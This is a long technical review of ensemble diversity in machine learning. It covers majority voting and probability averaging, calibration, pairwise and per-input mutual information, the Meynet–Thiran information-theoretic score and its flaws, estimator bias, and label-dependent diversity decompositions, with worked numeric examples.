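# Ensemble diversity measured by mutual information, and whether low diversity explains why ensembles fail to help

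## Ensembles, calibration and mutual information: the ideas needed

In machine learning, an ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called its members. Examples include random forests, which pool many decision trees, deep ensembles, which pool neural networks trained separately from different random starts, and, more recently, panels of language models that answer the same question. People usually hope that the ensemble will be more accurate than its members and attach more trustworthy probabilities to its answers. This requires diversity, meaning that the members differ in what they predict, because pooling copies of one model only returns that model's predictions. One way to measure diversity is with mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Many ensembles still bring little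 or no gain. Some researchers attribute this to members that are too alike, while others think members are alike mostly because they are all good.

### Votes and averages

Ensembles usually combine their members' predictions by one of two rules. Under majority vote, each member contributes one label and the most common label wins, though some studies require more than half the members to agree. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, scored ensembles of five language models both ways. If two members answer A and the other three give three different answers other than A, taking the most common answer returns A. Their majority rule needs three matching answers, so the ensemble abstains.

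Under probability averaging, each member supplies a probability for every label, and the ensemble takes the mean:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

An ensemble can combine its members by averaging their probabilities, p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x), where x is the input, y a label, M the number of members and pₘ the probabilities from member m. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes averaging as the common choice for deep ensembles. Majority voting can return a different label. For example, if three members put the probability of "yes" at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the majority vote is "yes", but averaging returns "no" because the mean is 0.40. A very confident member counts for more under averaging, which is an advantage only if its confidence is justified.

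### Why differences between members help

The classic argument for diversity can be illustrated with three members taking a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The vote is right in both cases, so it is 89.6% accurate. If the three members are identical, every vote is unanimous and accuracy stays at 80%.

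If each member has accuracy p, the majority vote of three independent members is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³, and that of three identical members with probability p. Adding independent members helps further. At 80% accuracy each, five members reach 94.2% and eleven reach 98.8%. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, if the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half.

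Members whose errors never overlap can do better together than members whose errors are independent. Suppose each of the three members errs on two of ten inputs. If no two err on the same input, the other two members outvote every mistake and the ensemble scores 100%. But if A and B are both wrong on one input, B and C on another, and A and C on a third, the vote scores 70%, worse than the 80% each member scores alone. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *When are ensembles really effective?* that in contrived cases a vote's error rate can reach twice the members' average. They also prove that it cannot exceed the average under a condition they call competence. Roughly, inputs on which slightly under half the members err must be at least as common as inputs on which slightly over half do. The condition held on the image, text and other tasks they checked.

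Members of real ensembles tend to fall between identical and independent, and are sometimes nearly identical. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily Buy and Sell calls on large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which by Zhang's formula makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters.

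*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a milder case. It used one audio-capable language model, set up in three different ways, to classify speakers at city council meetings. The three versions scored 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and their vote scored 87.7%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored 94.3%. Adding more members does not remove the effect of correlated errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the limit for agents that are 80% accurate, using error correlations measured between open-weight models of different families. Even with infinitely many agents, a majority vote keeps between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error, so an error rate of 20% falls to between about 4% and 18%.

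### Calibration

An ensemble may also improve calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them.

The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, sorted into five bins, of which two are empty:

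| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.063) + (3/9 × 0.200), or about 0.104. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

ECE depends on the number of bins. Using ten bins instead of five raises it to 0.176 for the same nine predictions. A low ECE also does not imply a good model. For example, if 70% of the pictures show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of 0. Many studies therefore also report log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over inputs. Log loss measures accuracy and calibration together.

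An ensemble that is well calibrated on one dataset can also be poorly calibrated on another. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained ensembles of five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules. The ECE was 0.014 on held-out images from the dataset used for training and 0.190 on an outside dataset.

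### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable that takes the value v with probability p(v), it is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The mutual information between two variables is the drop in the entropy of one that comes from learning the other:

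I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

Mutual information is the same whichever variable comes first, and it is zero when the variables are independent. In the table below, A and B are the labels that two ensemble members predict for 100 pictures, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs.

| A predicts | B predicts | True cats | True dogs | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| cat | dog | 8 | 8 | 16 |
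| dog | cat | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| dog | dog | 2 | 32 | 34 |

Each member is right on 80 pictures. B predicts "cat" half the time, so its label has an entropy of 1 bit if we don't know A's prediction. When A predicts "cat", B does too in 34 of 50 cases (68%), and a 68/32 split has an entropy of 0.904 bits. The case where A predicts "dog" is symmetrical. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.904, or about 0.096 bits. If B were a copy of A, the mutual information would be 1 bit.

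The 0.096 bits come from something harmless, namely that both members tend to be right. Conditional mutual information takes this out by asking what the two labels still share once the true label is known:

I(A; B | Y) = H(B | Y) − H(B | A, Y)

where Y is the true label. In practice this means computing the mutual information separately for the cats and for the dogs and averaging the results. Among the 50 cats, B predicts "cat" in 32 of the 40 cases where A does, and in 8 of the 10 cases where A does not. That is 80% either way, so A's label adds nothing, and the same goes for the dogs. The conditional mutual information is exactly zero, since these two members err independently. For two identical members of the same accuracy it would be 0.72 bits.

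### Two quantities with one name

The pairwise mutual information of an ensemble is the average of I(A; B) over every pair of members (ten pairs for five members), and a diversity score can be built on it. *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (2019) describes this averaging as standard for measures that compare two members at a time, including simpler counts of how often two members disagree or are both wrong. The calculation needs a whole dataset, because one picture yields only one label from each member. When pairwise mutual information is high, one member's label can largely be predicted from another's, so higher diversity means lower mutual information.

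Much of the deep-learning literature uses "mutual information" for something else, which applies to all members at once on a single input:

I(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ(x))

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, present it as the information shared by the label and the model's parameters. If we draw a member at random and then draw a label from its predicted probabilities, mutual information is the number of bits that the member's identity provides about the label. It is also called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

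Suppose an ensemble has two members and two possible labels. If one member gives the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the per-input mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both members give 0.5 and 0.5, the average has the same entropy, but the per-input mutual information is zero because the members give the same probabilities. This makes the quantity useful for finding inputs that an ensemble is not equipped to classify. Sadib and colleagues referred a scan to a radiologist if its per-input mutual information was above a threshold or its probability of cancer was intermediate. These rules referred 31% of the images from the original dataset and 84% of those from outside it.

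Per-input mutual information rises with diversity, while pairwise mutual information falls. If all members are identical, the per-input value is zero, its minimum, and the pairwise value is as high as the members' labels allow. "Low mutual information" may therefore describe a diverse ensemble or one whose members are similar. The two measures are not exact opposites, because the pairwise one ignores confidence. If two members assign 51% probability to opposite labels, the pairwise calculation counts this as a full disagreement, but their per-input mutual information is nearly zero.

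### What an ensemble has to beat

Whether an ensemble "fails to help" depends on what it is compared with, commonly its average member, its best member, or one larger model that uses the same compute. Studies that seem to conflict have often used different baselines. Suppose three members answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors and are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority vote is right 83.4% of the time, which is better than the average member's 73.3% but worse than the best member's 90%.

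The average member is the easiest baseline to beat. On log loss, averaging the members' probabilities never does worse than the average member, and it ties only when the members give the true labels the same probabilities. Suppose two members give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, an average of 1.74, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. The ensemble beats the average member but is worse than the better one. Accuracy has no such guarantee, as the 70% vote above showed. Theisen and colleagues measure improvement against the average member, as a fraction of its error rate.

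For networks that differ only in their random start, the average and best members are usually close, so it matters little which one the ensemble is compared with. For mixed panels of language models, it matters a great deal. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every set of three from pools of 20 to 30 language models and compared each set's vote with its strongest member. The vote beat that member in 9.95% of sets on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, which asks multi-step questions about documents. Kim calls this a strict criterion, and it is, because someone assembling an ensemble may not know in advance which member is best. But it is hard to justify running three models when one of them does better alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges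 of whether answers are correct, the best panel of three reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, with three times as many model runs.

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched compute, since an ensemble of M networks takes M times the training of one network. Results conflict even when the baseline is always a larger single model. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* that ensembles of image classifiers could be more accurate than one large classifier while using less computation. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) reports roughly equal performance for the same total number of parameters.

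For language models, whether an ensemble beats a single larger model on the same budget seems to depend on data and scale. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies training on a fixed dataset and finds that, at large enough sizes, two models of 300 million parameters beat one of 600 million. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared ensembles with a larger model that had either the same total parameters and training text, or the same total training compute, which it could spend partly on more text. Most of their ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally shrank as the models grew. They point out that the 2025 result relied on heavy reuse of the same data, with regularization tuned to suit. In the simplified setting of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening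 one model works better until the budget passes a threshold, after which adding members works better. The threshold depends on how wide the single model may get.

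## The case for pairwise mutual information between predicted labels

The most accurate models in a pool do not always make the best ensemble. In *Information Theoretic Combination of Classifiers With Application to Multiple SVMs*, Meynet and Thiran (2006) proposed choosing models whose predicted labels share a lot of information with the true label and little with each other. Meynet's doctoral thesis, *Information theoretic combination of classifiers with application to face detection* (2007), extended the method and tested it on more data.

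### From error rates to shared information

Their starting point is Fano's inequality, which links a classifier's error rate to the information its predictions carry. Write C for the true label, Ĉ for the predicted one, K for the number of classes and Pₑ for the error rate. Then

H(C | Ĉ) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(K − 1)

where h(Pₑ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Pₑ. The left side is the uncertainty about the true label that remains after we see the prediction. If a lot of uncertainty remains, the error rate can't be small. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the prediction carries half a bit about the label. Half a bit of uncertainty remains, so h(Pₑ) is at least 0.5 and the error rate is at least 11%.

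The best achievable error rate is also at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, a result of Hellman and Raviv that Brown pairs with Fano's inequality in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Multiple Classifier Systems*. With 0.4 bits remaining, the best classifier errs on between 7.9% and 20% of inputs. Meynet and Thiran also give a looser form of Fano's inequality, Pₑ ≥ (H(C) − I(C; Ĉ) − 1) / log₂ K. With two classes this form is useless because H(C) is at most 1 bit, so the right side is never positive. The sharper form supports the conclusion they need, that a good ensemble's vote carries a lot of information about the label.

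Meynet and Thiran use two facts about majority voting to relate the vote to its members. Three members can elect a label only if at least two of them choose it, so the probability of each outcome is at most a sum over pairs. When members err independently and each is right more than half the time, the vote of an odd number of them is at least as accurate as the average member. They put both facts into the formula for I(C; Ĉ) and conclude that raising each member's information about the label, while lowering the information that pairs share, tends to raise the vote's information about the label. They call this condition sufficient but not necessary, since an ensemble of similar members can also be accurate.

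I don't think member accuracy and pairwise mutual information are enough to determine how accurate an ensemble's vote will be. Suppose three members are each right 60% of the time on balanced two-class data, and every pair is wrong together on 15% of inputs. Any two members then agree on exactly half the inputs, and their labels share zero bits of mutual information, the minimum. If the three are never all wrong at once, the majority vote is right on 55% of inputs. If all three are wrong whenever two of them are, it is right on 85%.

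### The score

Meynet and Thiran turn the two aims into two quantities. Information theoretic accuracy (ITA) is the average information that members carry about the true label:

ITA = (1/M) Σ I(C; Cₘ)

Information theoretic diversity (ITD) is the reciprocal of the average pairwise mutual information, so it grows as members become less alike:

ITD = 1 / (average of I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) over all pairs)

They multiply these into one information theoretic score:

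ITS = (1 + ITA)³ (1 + ITD)

Meynet and Thiran based the cube on a simulation. They generated pairs of members with equal accuracy and plotted the information each pair shared against the information its members carried about the label. The curve was roughly quadratic. Accurate members therefore share information because they are accurate, so two of the three factors of (1 + ITA) compensate for this and the third rewards accuracy itself. They present the formula as one reasonable choice among several.

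### What the experiments found

They first checked whether mutual information predicts the gain from voting when accuracy is fixed. They generated 1,000 random two-class outputs for each of three equally accurate members and recorded how much more accurate the vote was than the members. They repeated this many times at accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Lower mutual information went with a larger gain at 0.7 and above, but not reliably at 0.5 and 0.6. Members that weak share almost no information (about 0.001 bits at 0.6 if their errors are independent), so the trials differed by little more than chance.

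Meynet and Thiran then drew each member's accuracy at random between 0.7 and 0.8, and mutual information became a poor predictor of which ensembles were best. They stress this result because nobody assembling a real ensemble can make all its members equally accurate.

The score was meant to fix the problem. The test on trained classifiers used a toy dataset of two banana-shaped clouds of points. The training data was split into 15 random subsets, and a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin, was trained on each. All 455 possible triplets of machines were tested. Triplets with high scores were very accurate, and the three best machines did not necessarily make the best triplet. The same happened with a mixed pool of five support vector machines, five linear classifiers and five nearest-neighbour classifiers.

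Meynet's thesis adds results on nine standard datasets with between two and ten classes. For each, Meynet trained 15 decision trees and compared the highest-scoring trio with the most diverse trio by the Q-statistic, which measures how strongly two members tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs. The highest-scoring trio had the lower error rate on eight of the nine datasets, and with seven trees the highest-scoring ensemble had the lower error rate on all nine. On the Iris flower data, the most diverse trio had an error rate of 25.7%, against 5.3% for the highest-scoring trio and 5.2% for the best single tree. *Information theoretic combination of pattern classifiers* (Meynet and Thiran, 2010) likewise reports that selecting by the score works better than selecting by diversity.

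*Ensemble creation and reconfiguration for activity recognition*, by Chavarriaga, Sagha and Millán, independently tested the score as a way to choose which body-worn sensors to combine, each with its own classifier. On 20 car-assembly activities, seven sensors chosen by the score reached 70.9%, compared with 47.8% for seven chosen by the Q-statistic and 60.5% for the average random set. The best of up to 100 random sets reached 77.7%.

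All these comparisons test a score that includes accuracy against measures that ignore it, and none includes a baseline that picks the most accurate members regardless of diversity. The score's advantage could therefore come entirely from ITA. This is quite likely with 20 classes, because members can carry up to 4.3 bits about the label, and the cubed accuracy term then tends to far outweigh the diversity term.

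### What recommends the measure

One advantage of pairwise mutual information as a measure of diversity is that it needs only the members' outputs on the same inputs, and no true labels. Chavarriaga and colleagues used this for sensors that join a system already in operation. They started with five sensors trained on three people and let the system discover others trained on three different people. Each new sensor came with an estimate of its own accuracy, and the system used about 150 unlabelled samples from a new user to estimate the mutual information between the new sensor's labels and those of the other sensors. The resulting ensembles generally outperformed the average random ensemble.

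The same formula works for any number of classes. Meynet simulated two to six classes and found the same general relationship between accuracy and diversity, with more diversity at a given accuracy when there were more classes.

Finally, mutual information detects any form of dependence between predicted labels, including some that would look like diversity if we only counted disagreements. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the extreme case of a two-class model and an "adversary" that always outputs the opposite label. The two disagree on every input but rely on exactly the same features. Their labels have as much mutual information as those of two identical models, because each label determines the other.

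However, a member that gives the same label to every input has zero mutual information with every other member, so it counts as perfectly diverse by this measure. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained models to minimize mutual information, and they added an optional penalty that keeps each model's overall mix of labels close to a chosen target.

### Better members look less diverse

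The main difficulty is that pairwise mutual information depends heavily on how accurate the members are. Suppose two members have accuracy p on balanced two-class data, with independent errors that are equally common in both classes. They agree, either both right or both wrong, with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², so the mutual information between their labels is 1 − h(a) bits. The table compares this value, in bits, with the value for members whose errors never coincide, which is as diverse as members of these accuracies can be.

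| Accuracy | Each member about the true label | Shared by a pair, independent errors | Shared by a pair, errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.278 |
| 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.547 | 0.531 |

The shared information in the third column rises almost sixfold from top to bottom, even though the errors stay independent. Someone using it to compare a 95% ensemble with an 80% one would conclude that the 95% ensemble's members were much more alike, when the only difference is that they are right more often.

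Mutual information can also be the same for ensembles with very different accuracy. Two members that are each right 90% of the time and never wrong together have 0.278 bits of mutual information. So do two members that are each right 80% of the time and share half their errors. With three members, a majority vote is always right if every pair is of the first kind, but only 70% to 90% accurate if every pair is of the second kind.

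This explains the results of the simulation with mixed accuracies. Independent members share about 0.019 bits at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.096 bits at 0.8, and the ensembles in that simulation shared between about 0.02 and 0.09 bits. Most of this variation, which Meynet and Thiran hoped would track diversity, probably came from differences in accuracy.

It also causes a problem for the score. Because ITD is a reciprocal, it becomes very large when members share almost no information, as weak members do if their errors are independent. For such errors on balanced two-class data, the printed formula gives about 945 for members that are right 60% of the time, 23.9 at 80% and 14.8 at 90%. Maximizing ITD over a pool that included near-random classifiers with independent errors would therefore select those classifiers.

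The experiments probably used a different formula from the printed one. Meynet's version for AdaBoost, a method that trains members one after another, divides (1 + ITA)³ by one plus the average pairwise mutual information, while the printed formula multiplies it by (1 + ITD). The AdaBoost version gives the same three ensembles scores of 1.09, 1.91 and 2.72, which rise with accuracy as they should. The 2006 report also plots scores just above 1 for a two-class face-detection task, although the printed formula can't go below 2 when there are two classes.

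### Must accurate members be alike?

Meynet and Thiran do not regard the link with accuracy as a flaw in the measure. They argue that accuracy and diversity really do conflict, and they offer an inequality as the reason:

I(C₁; C₂) ≥ ½ [I(C; C₁) + I(C; C₂)]

If this lower bound on pairwise mutual information were true, two members would always share at least as much information with each other as they carry, on average, about the label. The argument for it uses the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal can't add information about its source. The true label and the two members are treated as a chain, C → C₁ → C₂, so whatever the second member's output reveals about the label has to pass through the first member's. Repeating this with the members swapped and averaging the two results gives the bound.

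The problem is that the chain requires one member's output to carry no information about the label beyond what the other's already carries, as if the second member received only the first one's answer. In a real ensemble, each member receives the input. Suppose two members are right 80% of the time with independent errors, and the first one answers "cat". The picture is then a cat with probability 80%. If the second also answers "cat", this rises to 94%, and if it answers "dog", it falls to 50%, so the second answer adds information about the label. These members share 0.096 bits with each other and carry 0.278 bits each about the label, so the inequality fails by a wide margin.

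Meynet and Thiran's own simulation supports the same conclusion, because shared information grew roughly as the square of the information about the label. With two classes, both quantities lie between 0 and 1 bit, and squaring a number in that range makes it smaller.

Accuracy limits how much two ensemble members can disagree. If both have accuracy p, they are both right on at least 2p − 1 of the inputs, so they can disagree on at most 2(1 − p), whatever the number of classes. That limit is 40% of inputs at 80% accuracy and 10% at 95% accuracy. For strong members, independent errors already come close to the limit. On two-class data, two members with 95% accuracy and independent errors disagree on 9.5% of inputs.

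Accurate ensemble members must give mostly the same answers, but they can still make different mistakes. Two members that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90% of inputs even if they are never wrong together.

### Estimating it from counts

We estimate mutual information from a K × K table of counts, where K is the number of classes. Each cell holds the number of inputs on which one member predicted the row's label and the other predicted the column's. We divide each count by N, the number of inputs, to estimate probabilities, then put these into the formula to get the plug-in estimate.

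It tends to come out too high. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the error. An entropy estimated from a sample is too low on average, by about (K − 1)/2N nats for a variable with K values. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The pair of labels has K² possible values, so its entropy is too low by about (K² − 1)/2N. Mutual information is the sum of the two single entropies minus the joint one, which leaves an upward bias of

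(K − 1)² / 2N nats

With two classes and 1,000 inputs, this bias is 0.0007 bits, which hardly matters. With ten classes and 1,000 inputs it is 0.06 bits. With 100 classes and 10,000 inputs, two members with independent predictions would appear to share 0.71 bits. High mutual information means low diversity, so the bias makes ensembles look less diverse than they are, especially on small test sets with many classes.

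The formula assumes that every pair of labels can occur. Good members agree most of the time, so many cells of a large table may stay empty, which makes the bias smaller. When some combinations are missing from the data, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (K − 1)² with an effective number of degrees of freedom. For two identical members the bias is negative, because their mutual information equals the entropy of one member's labels, and the estimate of that entropy is too low.

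Subtracting the bias works well when the table is small relative to the sample, and badly otherwise. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several corrections on count tables built from neural networks, though not from ensembles. For small tables, subtracting the formula above changed the estimate by 0.11 bits on average, less than the variation between training runs. For large tables, it lowered the estimate by 3.7 bits on average and produced negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. The more elaborate corrections also failed on large tables, but their results looked plausible. Paninski (2003) warned that corrected estimates can remain biased, and that standard confidence intervals make them look far more precise than they are.

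Chavarriaga and colleagues' sensor system shows how quickly this becomes a problem. They filled a 400-cell table for 20 activities from about 150 samples. The formula gives a bias of 1.7 bits, when the mutual information can be at most 4.3 bits. They acknowledge that the estimate was not very accurate and that someone still needs to work out when it is reliable enough to use.

Another approach is smoothing, which adds a small count to every cell so that none is empty. This pulls the table towards independence and so lowers the estimate. In the earlier example of two members labelling 100 pictures of cats and dogs, adding one to each cell lowers the mutual information from 0.096 to 0.088 bits, a drop about the size of the bias. But adding one to each cell can make the estimate far too low in a large table. Suppose two identical members label 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 classes, so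 their mutual information is 6.64 bits. Adding one to each of the 10,000 cells doubles the total count, and the estimate drops to 2.36 bits. *Entropy Inference and the James-Stein Estimator* describes a shrinkage method that sets the amount of smoothing from the data.

### Use since 2020

Few studies since 2020 report pairwise mutual information between predicted labels for neural networks. *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) lists the most popular diversity measures as the correlation between outputs, the rate of disagreement and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) uses disagreement and Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare ensembles of five image classifiers. Fredsgaard and Schmidt average the divergence of each member's prediction from the ensemble's on a single input, which equals per-input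 mutual information.

A measure based on predicted labels discards the probabilities that neural networks output. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) criticizes label-based measures in general for this, and also for providing no useful gradient, which means a network can't learn to improve them directly. Lee and colleagues got around this by computing mutual information from the predicted probabilities over a batch of unlabelled inputs. They trained a network with two output heads to fit the labelled data while minimizing the mutual information between the heads on the unlabelled data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the method improved accuracy on the worst-served group by more than 15%. But they then used a few labels to pick the better head and discarded the other, so the result is evidence that the measure produces different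 models, not that combining them helps.

The methods most similar to Meynet and Thiran's score prune an ensemble down to a few members. *Ensemble Pruning based on Objection Maximization with a General Distributed Framework* (2018) balances each member's mutual information with the true label against a normalized distance between pairs of members, and *Sub-Architecture Ensemble Pruning in Neural Architecture Search* (2019) applies the same idea to parts of neural networks. The distance is one minus the ratio of two members' mutual information to their joint entropy. This normalization keeps the distance between 0 and 1 but doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. For members with independent errors on balanced two-class data, the distance falls from 0.95 at 80% accuracy to 0.62 at 95%.

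*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested 12 language models on yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions and built ensembles one model at a time. At each step, one baseline adds the model whose answers have the most information about the true label, minus the information they share with the answers of the models already chosen. This is a simpler combination of the two quantities Meynet and Thiran use. In one run, the baseline started with the strongest model, GPT-5-chat (83.1% accuracy), then added Llama-3.1-8B (66.0%) and GPT-4.1-nano (66.8%). Its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A version that also accounts for how the models' errors depend on one another chose stronger models from different developers and reached 16.3%.

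## The case for taking the true label into account

Two ensembles can produce the same pattern of answers and still differ by 20 points in accuracy. For example, each ensemble could have three members answering yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes". Each member is right 80% of the time and errs equally often on both kinds of question. The first ensemble, Pairs, is the one from the first section whose vote scored 70%. All three of its members are right on 70% of questions and exactly two are wrong on the other 30%, with each of the three possible pairs equally common. In the second ensemble, One-or-All, all three members are right on 60% of questions, exactly one is wrong on 30% (10% for each member), and all three are wrong on 10%.

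In both ensembles, all members agree on 70% of questions, and each member is the odd one out on 10%. Any measure that uses only the answers, such as pairwise mutual information, therefore has the same value for both. But the majority vote is right on 70% of questions in Pairs and 90% in One-or-All, because the odd one out is always right in Pairs and always wrong in One-or-All. Cases like this are the main argument for measures that use the true label. On this view, we can't tell whether similar predictions help or hurt an ensemble without knowing which predictions were right.

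### Good and bad disagreement

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under zero-one loss, the gap between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's error rate always depends on the true labels. Zero-one loss counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The result holds for any rule that combines the members, including majority voting.

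For two classes and a majority vote, they relate the result to an earlier formula by Brown and Kuncheva:

ensemble error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the average share of members that dissent from the vote when the vote is right, and bad diversity is the same share when the vote is wrong, both averaged over all inputs. In both Pairs and One-or-All, one member in three dissents on 30% of questions, for an average dissent of 10%. In One-or-All, the vote is right on all of those questions, so voting lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%. In Pairs, the vote is wrong on all of those questions, so voting raises the error rate from 20% to 30%.

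For log loss, a diversity measure that doesn't depend on the label exists only if the ensemble combines probabilities by a normalized geometric mean. For each label, this rule multiplies the probabilities from the M members, takes the M-th root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The geometric rule gives 0.75. If the true answer is "yes", the members' average loss is 0.576 bits and the ensemble's is 0.415. If it is "no", the losses are 2.161 and 2 bits. The ensemble gains 0.161 bits over its average member either way, so we can calculate the gain from the predictions alone.

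Ordinary probability averaging gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 in this example. The gain is then 0.061 bits if the answer is "yes" and 0.424 bits if it is "no". Deep ensembles usually average probabilities, so the label matters for them too.

### Two members

Mutual information can include the label as well. Write X₁ and X₂ for the predictions of two members and Y for the true label. What the two predictions reveal about the label together is what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds to it:

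I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

To find the added part, we can work out in two ways how much X₂ reveals about X₁ and Y together, starting with either X₁ or Y:

I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₂; Y | X₁) = I(X₂; Y) + I(X₂; X₁ | Y)

Solving for I(X₂; Y | X₁) and putting the result into the formula above gives

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Y)

Brown calls I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y) the relevancy of the two members, which is how much each member reveals about the label on its own. Relevancy differs from accuracy. A member that is wrong on every yes-or-no question has a relevancy of 1 bit, because reversing its answers always gives the correct label. I(X₁; X₂) is the members' redundancy, the same pairwise mutual information as before. I(X₁; X₂ | Y) is their conditional redundancy, the information the two predictions still share once we know the label. For yes-or-no questions,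 it measures how well one member's mistakes predict the other's.

The table gives the terms in bits for two members that are each right 80% of the time, under the same assumptions as above.

| How the errors fall | Relevancy, both members | Redundancy | Conditional redundancy | Total about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 0.556 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Both wrong on 10% of inputs | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.087 | 0.365 |
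| Independent errors | 0.556 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Never wrong together | 0.556 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.600 |

Adding an identical second member leaves the total at one member's 0.278 bits. Two members that are never wrong together carry 0.600 bits, more than the two carry separately. They agree on 60% of questions and are always right when they do. On the other 40% they disagree, and their answers give no information about the true label.

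Conditional redundancy is positive whether two members tend to make errors on the same examples or on different ones, since either pattern makes one member's mistakes informative about the other's. The formula adds this term, and Brown concludes that an ensemble needs strong correlations between members within each class. But raising it also changes the other terms. Identical members have the highest conditional redundancy in the table but the lowest total, because their redundancy is even higher.

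None of these pairs can beat 80% accuracy. When two equally accurate members disagree, we have no reason to prefer either answer, so the best we can do is follow them when they agree and pick one when they don't. This gives 80% in all four rows. The extra information helps us know when to be confident. With identical members we are 80% sure of every answer, while with members that are never wrong together we are certain when they agree and guessing when they disagree.

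In *On Output Independence and Complementariness in Rank-Based Multiple Classifier Decision Systems*, Saranlı and Demirekler use the added information I(X₂; Y | X₁) to measure how well one classifier complements another. They simulated five cases, each pairing the same best classifier with a different partner. Accuracy improved most with the partner whose outputs depended most strongly on the best classifier's within each class. They conclude that classifiers need not be independent for an ensemble to help. Their result assumes an ideal combiner, which always picks the most likely label based on how often each combination of outputs actually occurs with each label.

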